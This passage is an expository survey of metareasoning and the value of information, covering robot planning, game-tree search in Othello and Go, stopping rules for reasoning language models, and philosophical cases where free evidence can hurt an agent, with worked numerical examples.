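Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, object that the 2020 method has to calculate the value of information, which takes too long for a robot that plans as it goes. They calculate two simpler values for each possible first action. For the lower value, they assume that the robot ignores some future readings, so the best plan starting with that action is worth at least this much. For the upper value, they assume that the robot sees the true state at those steps, like a firm with Howard's clairvoyant, so the best plan starting with that action can't be worth more. If one action's lower value is above every other action's upper value, that action is the best. Otherwise, the program restores some of the readings and tries again.

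In the two-room problem, reporting "left" first has a lower value of 1.466 and an upper value of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. Reporting "right" first has a lower value of 0.866 and an upper value of 1.1. Since 1.466 is more than 1.1, the robot should report "left" first however accurate its sensor is, and it can establish this without considering any reading.

In a simulated navigation task, this method took 21 seconds instead of 346 for 10 steps, and its average reward was 12.50 instead of 12.64. A version based on tree search earned 7.53 with 0.05 seconds of planning, while the standard planner earned 7.46 with 2.5 seconds. Because these programs estimate the two values by sampling, the guarantee for the first holds only with high probability.

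Kong and Indelman also use such limits to decide when a robot can take its next action without planning again. While the robot carries out one action, the program checks whether the same second action would be best after each of the most likely readings. If it would be, and one of those readings arrives, the robot takes that action immediately. If a different reading arrives, it makes a new plan. In a simulated tunnel, the robot could skip planning at 24% of its steps, and its average reward was 231.3, compared with 235.7 when it planned every time.

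## A game program: deciding which moves are worth analysing

The robot's planner saved calculation by ignoring readings. A program that plays a board game such as Othello is given the whole board, so it has no readings to ignore. The best move is uncertain only because working out all the consequences would take too long. Analysing a move is therefore like making an observation that takes time.

Suppose move A is certain to be worth 0.5, while move B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.9. If the program has to move at once, it should choose A, because B is worth only 0.45 on average. If it analyses B first, it will play B when B turns out to be worth 0.9 and A otherwise, for an expected result of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The analysis is therefore worth 0.2, and the program should do it if the time it takes would lower the expected result by less than that. If A were worth 0.95, analysing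 B would be worth nothing, although the program would be just as uncertain about B. The analysis is worth most, 0.225, when A is worth 0.45, the same as B's average.

The value of B follows from the rules of the game, so a reasoner that could calculate instantly would already know it. The probabilities in the example are the program's estimates of what its own analysis will find.

### Russell and Wefald's theory

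James Matheson noted in 1968 that Howard's theory also applies to calculations, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control a chess program. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, illustrate the theory with a chief executive who is about to make an unpopular decision, such as closing factories, and could first spend a week running a simulation.

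At any moment the program has a default action α, the one it would take if it stopped reasoning now. A computation S may lead it to prefer a different action, α_S. The net value of the computation is

E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

The first term is the value of computation, and the second is the utility lost to the time S takes. Both utilities in the first term take account of what S reveals, which matters when S analyses the default action. Suppose the program expects move A to be worth 0.5, but analysis would show that it is worth either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Move B is certainly worth 0.45. If A turns out to be worth 0.2, the program switches to B and gains 0.25. This happens half the time, so the analysis is worth 0.125.

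The control rule has two steps:

1. Do the computation with the highest expected net value, and repeat until no computation has a positive net value.
2. Take the action that now looks best.

Writing the loss from delay as a separate term assumes that delay reduces the value of every action by the same amount, which depends only on how long the computation takes. This is reasonable for a program playing against a clock, but it fails if waiting rules out some options and not others, for example if a buyer for one of the factories is about to withdraw.

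The program also needs probabilities for the possible results of a computation. Russell and Wefald suggested taking them from statistics on past computations, such as how much searching deeper from a position usually changes its score.

The formula is exact only for a computation that leads straight to an action. Otherwise the program may go on computing, and the true value is an average over every sequence of computations that could follow. To avoid this calculation, Russell and Wefald made two simplifications. The program considers only single computations, and it values each one as if it had to act immediately afterwards. The second simplification, called the single-step assumption, makes the rule myopic, like the procedure that led the doctor to stop testing too soon.

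### Othello and puzzles

The standard method for game programs at the time was alpha-beta search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring moves and its opponent the lowest-scoring ones. It skips positions that can't affect the result. If move A is worth 0.5 and the opponent has a reply to move B that gives the program at most 0.3, the program can reject B without looking at the other replies.

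*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program called MGSS* that analysed whichever position had the highest estimated net value of analysis. It beat alpha-beta search at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions in the same way.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, which dates from 1990, improved the method by letting the program examine replies one at a time. The program must then estimate the value of positions where it has examined only some of the replies. Suppose the opponent has two replies. One leaves the program in a position worth 0.6, and the other, not yet examined, is equally likely to leave it in one worth 0.2 or 0.8. The opponent will choose the second reply if it is worse for the program, so the original position is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5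 × 0.6 = 0.4 on average. Ordinary search would score it at 0.6 until it examined the second reply.

Russell's program also tests whether analysing a position could change the choice of move. Suppose move A is worth 0.5 and the opponent has two replies to move B, with estimates of 0.3 and 0.4. Raising the second estimate alone leaves B at 0.3, because the opponent would still choose the first reply. Raising the first alone makes B worth at most 0.4, which is still less than A, so the program analyses neither reply.

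That can be a mistake if both estimates might rise. Suppose the first reply is worth 0.9 with probability 1/3 and the second 0.8 with probability 1/2, and each is worth 0 otherwise. Both are good for the program with probability 1/6, in which case B is worth 0.8, a gain of 0.3 over the current best move. Analysing both replies is therefore worth 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05. Russell and Wefald themselves called the single-step assumption "untenable in general".

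Russell played the new program against alpha-beta searches of two depths:

| Alpha-beta depth | Wins, Russell's program | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions examined, Russell's program | Positions examined, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Because he had adjusted the cost of time so that his program would play at least as well as its opponent, the main result is that it examined fewer positions, about a fifth as many in the first match and a sixty-first as many in the second. Eight games are too few to show that it also played better, since a program equal to its opponent would score at least that well about 14% of the time.

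Counting positions leaves out the time the program spends deciding which ones to examine. Frank makes this objection to the results for MGSS* in *Rational partial state-graph search*. The running time of MGSS* also grew faster than the number of positions in its tree. Frank still credits Russell and Wefald with the first principled rule for when to stop searching. Eric Baum and Warren Smith later developed a method that doesn't need the single-step assumption.

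Russell and Wefald also applied the theory to problems without an opponent, including the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Prasangsit (1999), in *Application to Problem-Solving Search*, summarises how their algorithm, DTA*, chooses what to analyse. Suppose the best first move seems to lead to a solution in 20 steps and the next best in 22. In these problems, looking further ahead can only raise an estimate, so analysis can change the choice only by raising the first estimate above 22. A move's estimate is the lowest estimate among the positions it can lead to, so every one below 22 has to rise. The algorithm starts with the position whose estimate is least likely to rise far enough, because if it doesn't, analysing the others can't change the choice.

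### Why a simulated game is not a bet

Game programs also use Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the robot's planner. Its usual version, UCT, uses a rule designed for bandit problems to choose which moves to simulate. In these problems, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each play earns money and provides information, so the gambler has to balance the two.

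Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, argue that the bandit model is wrong here. A simulated game brings no reward, and the computing time it takes usually doesn't depend on how good the simulated move is. Only the final choice matters, so this is what statisticians call a selection problem. A bandit rule treats a bad result as a loss, so it too rarely simulates moves that look bad. It also doesn't determine when to stop, because it assumes the gambler will go on playing.

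In one published example, the first move wins exactly half the time, and the second wins either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. A gambler facing two slot machines with these odds might reasonably keep playing the first for the money, but the program learns nothing by simulating the first move, because its win rate is already known. Each simulated win for the second move doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each loss halves them. If each simulation takes computing time worth 0.005 of a win, the program should simulate the second move until its wins and losses differ by two. It should then play the second move if wins are ahead, and the first otherwise. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, which use time worth 0.018 of a win, and raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55.

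Hay and colleagues prove that under the best rule

average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / cost of one computation

Here, perfect information is worth 1/12, or about 0.083, so the limit on the average number of simulations is about 17. After any two simulations that start from a tie, there is a 4/9 chance of another tie (the paper gives 1/3), which puts the program back where it began. It should then continue, because the time already used makes no difference to what it should do next. About once in 660 decisions, it will run at least 18 simulations, for a total time penalty of 0.09 or more. An optimal program can therefore lose more to computing time on a single decision than perfect information was worth at the start.

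In other problems, the number of computations worth running has a fixed maximum. Hay and colleagues prove that if the myopic rule would stop now, and would also stop in every situation that further computation could lead to, then stopping is optimal. They apply this to a choice between a move with a known value λ and one whose chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. After n simulations of the second move, one more is worth at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). This limit falls as n grows because each result shifts the estimate less than the one before. If λ is 0.5 and the program counts each simulation as a loss of 0.01, it should never run more than 22.

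They also show that a program can't always choose what to analyse by giving each move a separate score. Consider three moves:

- The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, with equal probability.
- The second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability.
- The third has a known value.

Finding the exact value of either of the first two moves reduces the program's payoff by 0.2. If the third move is worth 0, the program should analyse the first, because a value of 1.5 would beat the second move's average of 1, whereas the program would choose the second move even at its worse value. If the third move is worth 1, the program should start with the second. By contrast, in a standard bandit problem with independent machines and a constant discount on future payouts, the gambler can calculate a score for each machine separately and always play the one with the highest score.

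### A better approximation and a test in Go

Since the myopic rule often stops too early, Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule. It allows for any number of further simulations, but only of one move at a time, and treats the estimates for the other moves as fixed. In a simulated choice among 25 moves, it did significantly better than every other rule they tested, after subtracting a penalty for each simulation. The myopic rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so reducing the penalty then helped little.

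The blinkered rule needs prior probabilities, which a Go program doesn't have. For Go, Hay and colleagues used an upper limit on the value of more simulations. For a move that isn't currently the best, the limit per simulation is roughly

(2 × (1 − m) / n) · exp(−1.37 · (m − x)² · n)

where m is the best move's average result, x is the other move's average, and n is the number of simulations of the other move so far. Suppose the best move wins 60% of its simulations and another wins 50%. After 100 simulations of the second move, another one is worth at most about 0.002. After 1,000, it is worth less than a billionth.

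The researchers added this method to Pachi, a strong Go program, and played 1,000 games on a 9 × 9 board for each setting. The new version used the limit only to choose among its immediate moves. Deeper in the tree, where simulations serve to improve an estimate rather than to choose a move, it used UCT. It stopped when no simulation could be worth more than 0.000001, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the original UCT version. The advantage was largest for intermediate budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, the saved simulations were of little use later. The researchers chose the threshold by playing against the same opponent, so the 64% may slightly overstate the improvement.

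Tree search programs still use bonuses based on how often they have tried a move. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) treats these bonuses as approximations to the value of computation, not as a sign that uncertainty is worth reducing for its own sake.

### Reasoning about what to reason about

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a program that applied the theory consistently would have to work out whether the estimate was worth making, then whether working that out was worthwhile, and so on without end. Frank (1994), in *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, regards this as a fundamental gap in decision theory. An agent with limited time can't know that applying the theory to a decision is better than guessing.

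One reply is to make the estimates so quick that nobody needs to ask whether they are worth making. Russell's tests for irrelevant positions need only a few comparisons, and his program looked up some of the probabilities in precomputed tables. One short formula gives the limit used in Go.

A made-up case shows why the regress may do little harm in practice. Suppose analysis takes time worth 0.05, and gains 0.2 in 30% of positions and nothing in the rest. Always analysing then gives a net gain of 0.01 on average. A quick test that picks out the right positions would gain 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, which is 0.035 more, so it is worth using if it takes time worth less than 0.035. If the test takes time worth 0.01, a further calculation about whether to run it could save at most that 0.01. Each level can save no more than the time used by the level below it, as long as that level makes no mistakes.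 Real tests do make mistakes, and correcting them could be worth more.

Another approach is to do the reasoning about reasoning in advance. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents a method that learns a rule for choosing computations, because choosing them optimally is intractable. The method uses the fact that the value of a computation lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information. In the Othello example with two replies, these bounds would be 0 and 0.05. Training takes time, but the program can use the learned rule in every later decision.

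Russell later proposed judging whole programs instead of single computations. In Schut and Wooldridge's account, an agent is "bounded optimal" if its program is the best one that its machine could run in its environment. Such a program doesn't have to justify its own reasoning while it runs. Instead, the designer has the difficult task of finding the program, which may no longer be the best if the environment changes.

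### When should a language model stop thinking?

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Each additional token (a word or part of a word) takes time and costs money. Several papers from 2026 derive rules for when a model should stop reasoning.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the general condition for a program that can refine its answer up to some maximum number of times. Let W_d be the value of stopping after d refinements, F_d the best result obtainable from that point on, and c the cost of each refinement. Then

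F_d = max{W_d, F_{d+1} − c}

and the program should stop when W_d is at least F_{d+1} − c. Suppose the values of stopping after 0, 1, 2 and 3 refinements are 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, and each refinement costs 0.05. The first adds nothing by itself, so a myopic program would stop immediately with 0.5. The best plan is to refine twice, for a net result of 0.6.

A simpler stopping rule is enough if revision never lowers an answer's quality. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that repeatedly revise their own answers. Under its assumptions about how revision works, the best rule is to stop as soon as the answer's quality reaches a fixed threshold, however many revisions remain. The proof resembles Hay and colleagues' argument about the myopic rule, because an answer above the threshold stays above it after any further revision. The paper uses simulation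 to estimate the best threshold for each of three models. In practice, the model has to judge the quality of its own answer, and a mistake could make it stop at the wrong time.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) points out that a myopic rule for handing a task to a stronger model leaves out the chance that a little more work will make help unnecessary. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and asking for help carries a loss of 0.2 and leaves a 10% chance of error, for an expected loss of 0.3. An agent that thinks it has a 65% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.35 if it answers now, so it should prefer help. But if one more step with a loss of 0.02 would reveal whether its own answer is right, it should take that step first. It would then need help only 35% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.125.

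*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) scores each possible stopping point as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for each token used. Its system, BELT, learns to predict the outcomes separately from the penalty. If 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.80 to 0.84, it is worth continuing at a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens but not at 0.06. The prediction is the same in both cases, so changing the penalty requires only a new stopping rule. Models don't seem to make this trade-off well unaided. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared token budget among questions, they respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth.

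A common shortcut is to stop planning when the program's score for its plan stops improving. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) proves that no rule based only on such scores can be right in every case. Two tasks can produce identical scores even though further planning would help in one and hurt in the other. If the gain and the harm are both 0.1, any fixed rule loses 0.1 on one of the tasks, and a rule that stops at random still loses at least 0.05 on average on one of them. To do better, the program needs evidence of how its scores relate to success.

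The computation used by the stopping rule itself also matters, as it did for MGSS*. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which surveys and tests existing methods, warns that they may leave out the computation needed to check whether an answer is good enough, and that they may not carry over to other models and tasks. It therefore includes this overhead when comparing each method with the least reasoning that would have been enough in hindsight.

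## Declining free information: when the basic theorem fails

A game program skips an analysis when the time it would take is worth more than the likely gain. Some agents also do better to decline a free observation. The theorem that free information can't hurt depends on the agent being able to ignore what it observes. In most of the exceptions, the agent knows beforehand that it would not ignore the observation, even if ignoring it were better.

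### What the theorem assumes

In a 1931 paper in *Mind*, Hosiasson asked why people prefer probabilities that take more data into account. According to Pettigrew, the paper went beyond the familiar theorem by proving that if two observations are free and one reveals everything the other does, the more informative one is worth at least as much. Ramsey's two pages of notes, which Skyrms describes, cover observations that only change the probability of what matters, as a weather forecast does. In 1954, the statistician L. J. Savage gave the shortest argument, that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

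Good's 1967 note used the theorem to defend the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should use all the evidence they have. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, object that the theorem is about whether to look for more evidence, and that someone who declines to look can still use all the evidence they have.

The proof makes five assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility.
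- The agent has a single probability for each possibility.
- The agent will update by Bayes' rule, and knows this beforehand.
- The observation tells the agent which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true.
- Looking doesn't change the outcomes or anything they depend on.

The assumption about updating can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose the walker with the 80% forecast sometimes reads it backwards and acts accordingly. Reading it correctly raises the expected utility from 7 to 7.88, while reading it backwards lowers it to 5.12. The walker should therefore look only if the chance of misreading is below about 32%. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues more generally that agents who are unsure they will update correctly can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information.

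Skyrms illustrates the last assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

### A coin and a claim of unknown probability

Some philosophers think a person can reasonably have no single probability for a claim. For example, a person may have no basis for choosing 0.3 over 0.7 as the probability that a company they have never heard of made a profit last year. The theory of imprecise probability represents such a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one.

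Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and offers the agent a bet that pays 3 on heads and costs 2 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Before deciding, the agent can learn for free whether the coin and the claim about the company "agree", meaning that the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or tails and the claim is false.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. The coin and the claim agree if the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or if it lands tails and the claim is false. This has probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. The probability of heads is p given that they agree and 1 − p given that they disagree.

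| Probability of the claim | Bet's value if they agree | Bet's value if they disagree | What the answer would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

An agent with any one of these probabilities would neither gain nor lose by hearing the answer. But our agent's set includes every p from 0 to 1, so after either answer its probabilities for heads range from 0 to 1, a widening called dilation.

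The agent's choice depends on its decision rule. Gamma-maximin, for example, judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set of probabilities. Before the answer, the bet is worth 0.5 under every probability, so the agent takes it. After either answer, the bet's lowest expected value is −2, so the agent declines it and gets 0. An agent that foresees this will refuse to hear the answer, and would pay up to 0.5 to avoid hearing it.

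Looking harms the agent only if the range of possible values for p is wide enough. If p could only be between 0.45 and 0.55, the bet would be worth at least 0.25 after either answer, so the agent would take it in both cases and lose nothing by looking.

*Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives a similar example, which Wheeler credits to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. The agent bets on whether a coin and a football result agree, and learning how the coin landed leaves the agent worse off. Wheeler uses the example against the common view that extra information can hurt only when other players are involved.

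### The committee that cannot trust itself

Bradley and Steele analyse a problem of this kind by picturing the set of probabilities as a committee with one member for each probability. In the coin example, the member who is sure that the claim is true wants to bet if the answer is "agree" and decline otherwise, and expects to average 1.5. The member who is sure it is false wants to do the reverse, and also expects 1.5. Each would therefore vote to hear the answer if they alone made the later choice. But the whole committee makes that choice, and if it follows its most pessimistic member, it will decline the bet after either answer. Every member knows this, so they all vote not to hear the answer.

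They compare this reasoning with that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens. He treated his later self as someone whose choices he could predict but not control.

Bradley and Steele then ask whether a more permissive rule would do better. It excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every probability in the set. After either answer, this rule allows the agent to bet or decline, because the committee disagrees. The member who is sure of the claim can't predict which the agent will do, so for that member looking could be worth −1, 0, 0.5 or 1.5, while not looking is worth 0.5. Neither is clearly better, so the rule allows both.

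They prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. The rule always allows the option a member ranks best after each answer, so one possible value of looking is the value the member would get by choosing alone. By Good's theorem, this is at least the value of not looking. The value of not looking therefore can't exceed every possible value of looking.

The result gives an agent limited protection, because the permissive rule still allows the agent to pay to avoid the answer. The rule also allows the agent to hear the answer and then decline the bet whatever the answer is, which gives up a bet that beforehand had an expected value of 0.5 under every member.

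An agent with imprecise probabilities can find it harder to look and ignore the result than never to look. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that such agents are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. Ignoring an observation that the diagram test shows to be irrelevant is safe if the diagram is right for every probability distribution in the agent's set. The observation then can't change any action's expected utility under any of those distributions, so it can't cause dilation.

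### Infinitely many possibilities

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld, discusses a problem much like Bradley and Steele's and also considers agents who value their own ignorance. In related work, Seidenfeld and colleagues showed that free information can have negative value even for an agent who has one precise probability and maximises expected utility, if the agent's probabilities violate countable additivity, a standard rule about infinite sums.

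Suppose, for example, someone has picked two whole numbers, X and Y, and the agent thinks no number is more likely than any other. Each number must then have probability 0, although together they have probability 1. This is inconsistent with standard probability theory, but some statisticians accept it. By symmetry, the agent can assign probability ½ to Y being larger. A bet that pays 1 if Y is larger and loses 2 otherwise then has an expected value of −0.5, so the agent declines it.

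Suppose the agent learns that X is a million. Only finitely many numbers are a million or less, so the agent becomes certain that Y is larger and takes the bet. The same would happen for any value of X. The agent therefore knows that learning X would lead it to take a bet it now thinks is bad, so it would pay up to 0.5 not to learn X. This can't happen when there are only finitely many possibilities, as in most of the problems earlier in the report.

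### Caring about risk as well as the average

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory lets an agent care about the spread of possible results as well as their average. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Someone who maximises expected utility uses the probability itself, but a cautious agent might use its square, so a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

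Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives an example with a choice between two gambles:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent can find out for free whether state 3 holds. With squared probabilities, the gambles have these values:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
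|---|---|---|
| without looking | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| after learning it is not state 3 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| after learning it is state 3 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that looks will choose B whenever the choice matters. Before looking, it values that plan at only 0.14, so it prefers to choose A without looking. It would give up as much as 0.14 to avoid the observation. The agent switches to B because ruling out state 3 doubles the chance of winning 4, from 1/3 to 2/3, so the squared probability quadruples.

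An agent that maximised expected utility would choose B with or without the observation, so the observation would neither help nor harm it. Whether an observation is safe to receive therefore depends on the agent's attitude to risk, as well as the probabilities and utilities. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes such cases to the risk of misleading evidence, which the chance of helpful evidence doesn't always offset.

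Preferences like these are common. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, a person holds one of 100 lottery tickets and faces two separate choices:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| First choice, risky | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| Second choice, safe | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £0 | £5m |

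Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Suppose they can first learn whether their ticket is between 1 and 89. If it is, the options in each choice pay the same. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so they will pick safe in both or risky in both. In one of the choices, they will then take an option they now reject, which gives them a reason not to look.

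These preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires anyone who prefers one prize to another to also prefer a gamble on the first prize to the same gamble on the second. Bradley and Steele show that whenever an agent's preferences reverse in this way, there is some free evidence that the agent would pay to avoid.

### Evidence the agent cannot identify

An observation can be wrong without being harmful. The walker's 80% forecast is wrong on one day in five, but the walker knows exactly what the forecast was and how far to trust it. The theorem fails when the agent conditions on the content of the evidence without allowing for how the agent got it.

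Pettigrew gives the example of a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will answer "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and costs 2 otherwise, so its expected value without an answer is −1/3. Someone who takes the answer literally will give teal a probability of ½ after either answer, so they will always take the bet and lose 1/3 on average.

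A listener who knows how the owner answers can work out that "teal or ochre" means ochre. This listener will bet only after "rose or teal", for an average gain of 1/3, and has no need to ignore the answer. The listener should update on the fact that the owner gave the answer, not only on its literal meaning.

This remedy isn't always available. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, adapts Timothy Williamson's example of someone glancing at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. The glance shows the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 52, the viewer learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53, two of which are odd. The glance therefore makes "odd" 67% likely when the true position is even, and vice versa.

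Suppose the viewer can buy a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, neither is worth buying, because each wins half the time. After looking, the viewer always buys the wrong one and loses 60 cents. A viewer who knew that the glance had left exactly 51, 52 and 53 as possibilities could infer that the hand was at 52. Ahmed and Salow argue that the viewer doesn't know this, because if the hand were at 53 the glance would have left 52, 53 and 54, and the viewer can't tell the two cases apart.

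Other philosophers deny that people can be mistaken about their evidence in this way. Ahmed and Salow reply that the principle of looking before you leap should not depend on settling this dispute. They concede that looking does no harm if the glance strongly favours the true position. If it gave the true position 80% and each neighbour 10%, the viewer would always buy the winning ticket. But if each neighbour gets more than 25%, there is some ticket price that makes looking a mistake.

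The theorem doesn't require evidence to divide the possibilities into separate groups. Pettigrew describes weaker conditions, which the economist John Geanakoplos published in 1989. One is that, for any two possible pieces of evidence, either they are incompatible or one includes the other. The handkerchief answers and the clock glances break this condition because they partly overlap.

A machine that stores its sensor readings can usually avoid the problem, because it can check which reading it received and work out what would have produced it. The danger is greater when it keeps only a summary of what a reading seemed to show.

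### When others know that you know

In a game, information can hurt a player by changing what other players do. Wheeler takes an example from the economist Martin Osborne. One player, the customer, can stay out of a deal and get 1, or trade with the other player, the dealer. The customer gets 2 from trading if the dealer acts fairly and 0 otherwise. The dealer can also try one of two tricks. Only one of them works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. If the customer stays out, the dealer gets 2ε for acting fairly and 3ε for using the trick that works, where ε is a number between 0 and 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the dealer's payoffs are:

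| | Dealer acts fairly | Dealer uses the trick that works | Dealer uses the trick that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer stays out | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Customer trades | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A dealer who doesn't know which trick works would average only 0.6 or 1.5 by guessing, so acting fairly is better. The customer can predict this and trades, and both get 2. A dealer who knows which trick works always does better by using it. If the customer knows the dealer has this information, the customer stays out and the dealer gets only 1.2.

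The information would be worth 1 to the dealer if it stayed secret, because the customer would still trade and the dealer would get 3. Once the customer knows the dealer has it, the dealer loses 0.8. The dealer would like to promise to ignore the information, but the customer has no reason to believe this. The dealer can solve the problem by remaining ignorant in a way the customer can see. Similarly, in George Akerlof's used-car market, buyers who fear that dealers know which cars are bad may not buy. Wheeler points out that trade could resume if dealers became as ignorant as their customers, although in practice dealers have used certificates and warranties to share what they know.

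A decision maker's own choice can play a similar role if they treat it as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take only a closed box or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a psychological test predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time. Evidential decision theory values an action by its expected payoff given that the person chooses it, so it values taking only the closed box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000.

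Suppose the person can look inside the closed box first, and the test is just as accurate for people who get this chance. Whatever they saw, they would take both boxes, since the extra $1,000 would be there either way. Skyrms points out that an evidential decision theorist would therefore refuse to look. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends taking both boxes with or without looking, and looking would do no harm.

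### Replies to the exceptions

One reply is that the information was not free. Someone choosing between a walk and reading *Murder on the Orient Express* would rather not learn who the murderer is because, as Bradley and Steele point out, knowing this makes the book less enjoyable. The theorem assumes that getting the information leaves the outcomes unchanged, so this isn't a counterexample. The same reply can cover the dealer, whose knowledge drives away the customer.

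The coin bet pays 3 or loses 2 whether or not the agent has heard the answer, so the answer isn't costly in the sense of changing the payoffs. A defender of the claim that free information never hurts could still call any information costly if the agent's own decision theory rejects it, but Bradley and Steele object that this would make the claim empty.

Another reply, which Ye attributes to the economist Peter Wakker and the philosopher Ray Briggs, is that the exceptions count against the decision theories that produce them. A bookmaker could charge someone with Allais's preferences a dollar to withhold information, and so sell them a gamble they could have had for nothing. Ahmed and Salow list several answers, including that such bookmakers are rare and that the free gamble was never really available, because the person knew they would choose differently after learning the information.

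Ahmed and Salow add that the value of free evidence can't be a neutral reason to reject theories like Buchak's, since someone who gives extra weight to bad results will also give extra weight to the chance that evidence misleads. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this attitude to risk is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable for someone who wants accurate beliefs. Expected utility theory also has the strange consequence that a risk-averse person who would always refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

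The objection is more persuasive for the coin example. An agent that hears the answer and then judges by the worst case gives up a bet that was worth 0.5 beforehand under every probability in its set. The objection fails against the clock example, where the viewer maximises expected utility throughout.

The remaining reply is to restate the principle. Ahmed and Salow propose that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer, because it could program a computer to place the bet by a rule chosen in advance. In the coin example, there are four possible rules: always bet, never bet, bet only if the coin and the claim agree, and bet only if they disagree. The agent that judges by the worst case values these at 0.5, 0, −1 and −1, so it picks the first and loses nothing. In the clock example,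 a device that detected the exact position could buy the winning ticket every time and gain 40 cents.

Ye's version keeps the idea of gathering evidence but limits it to agents certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. For them, a more informative observation is always at least as good as a less informative one, because it makes at least as many plans available. For example, someone with a 90% forecast can do anything someone with an 80% forecast can do, by reversing the forecast at random one time in eight. This argument doesn't depend on expected utility, so it also covers Buchak's theory. The cautious agent choosing between Ye's two gambles can look, stick to gamble A, and still have a plan worth 0.28.

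Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would stick to such a plan. Edward McClennen thought so, while Seidenfeld and others hold that an agent should choose afresh at each step and plan around the later choices it predicts it will make. An agent of the second kind can safely hear whether the coin and the claim agree if it places the bet first.

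## Waiting for exam results: how people treat observations that change nothing

People sometimes pay for information that seems unable to change what they do. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported the best-known case in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked about 200 students to imagine being tired at the end of term and having the chance to buy a cheap five-day Christmas holiday in Hawaii. The offer ended the next day. The students could buy the holiday, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for one more day.

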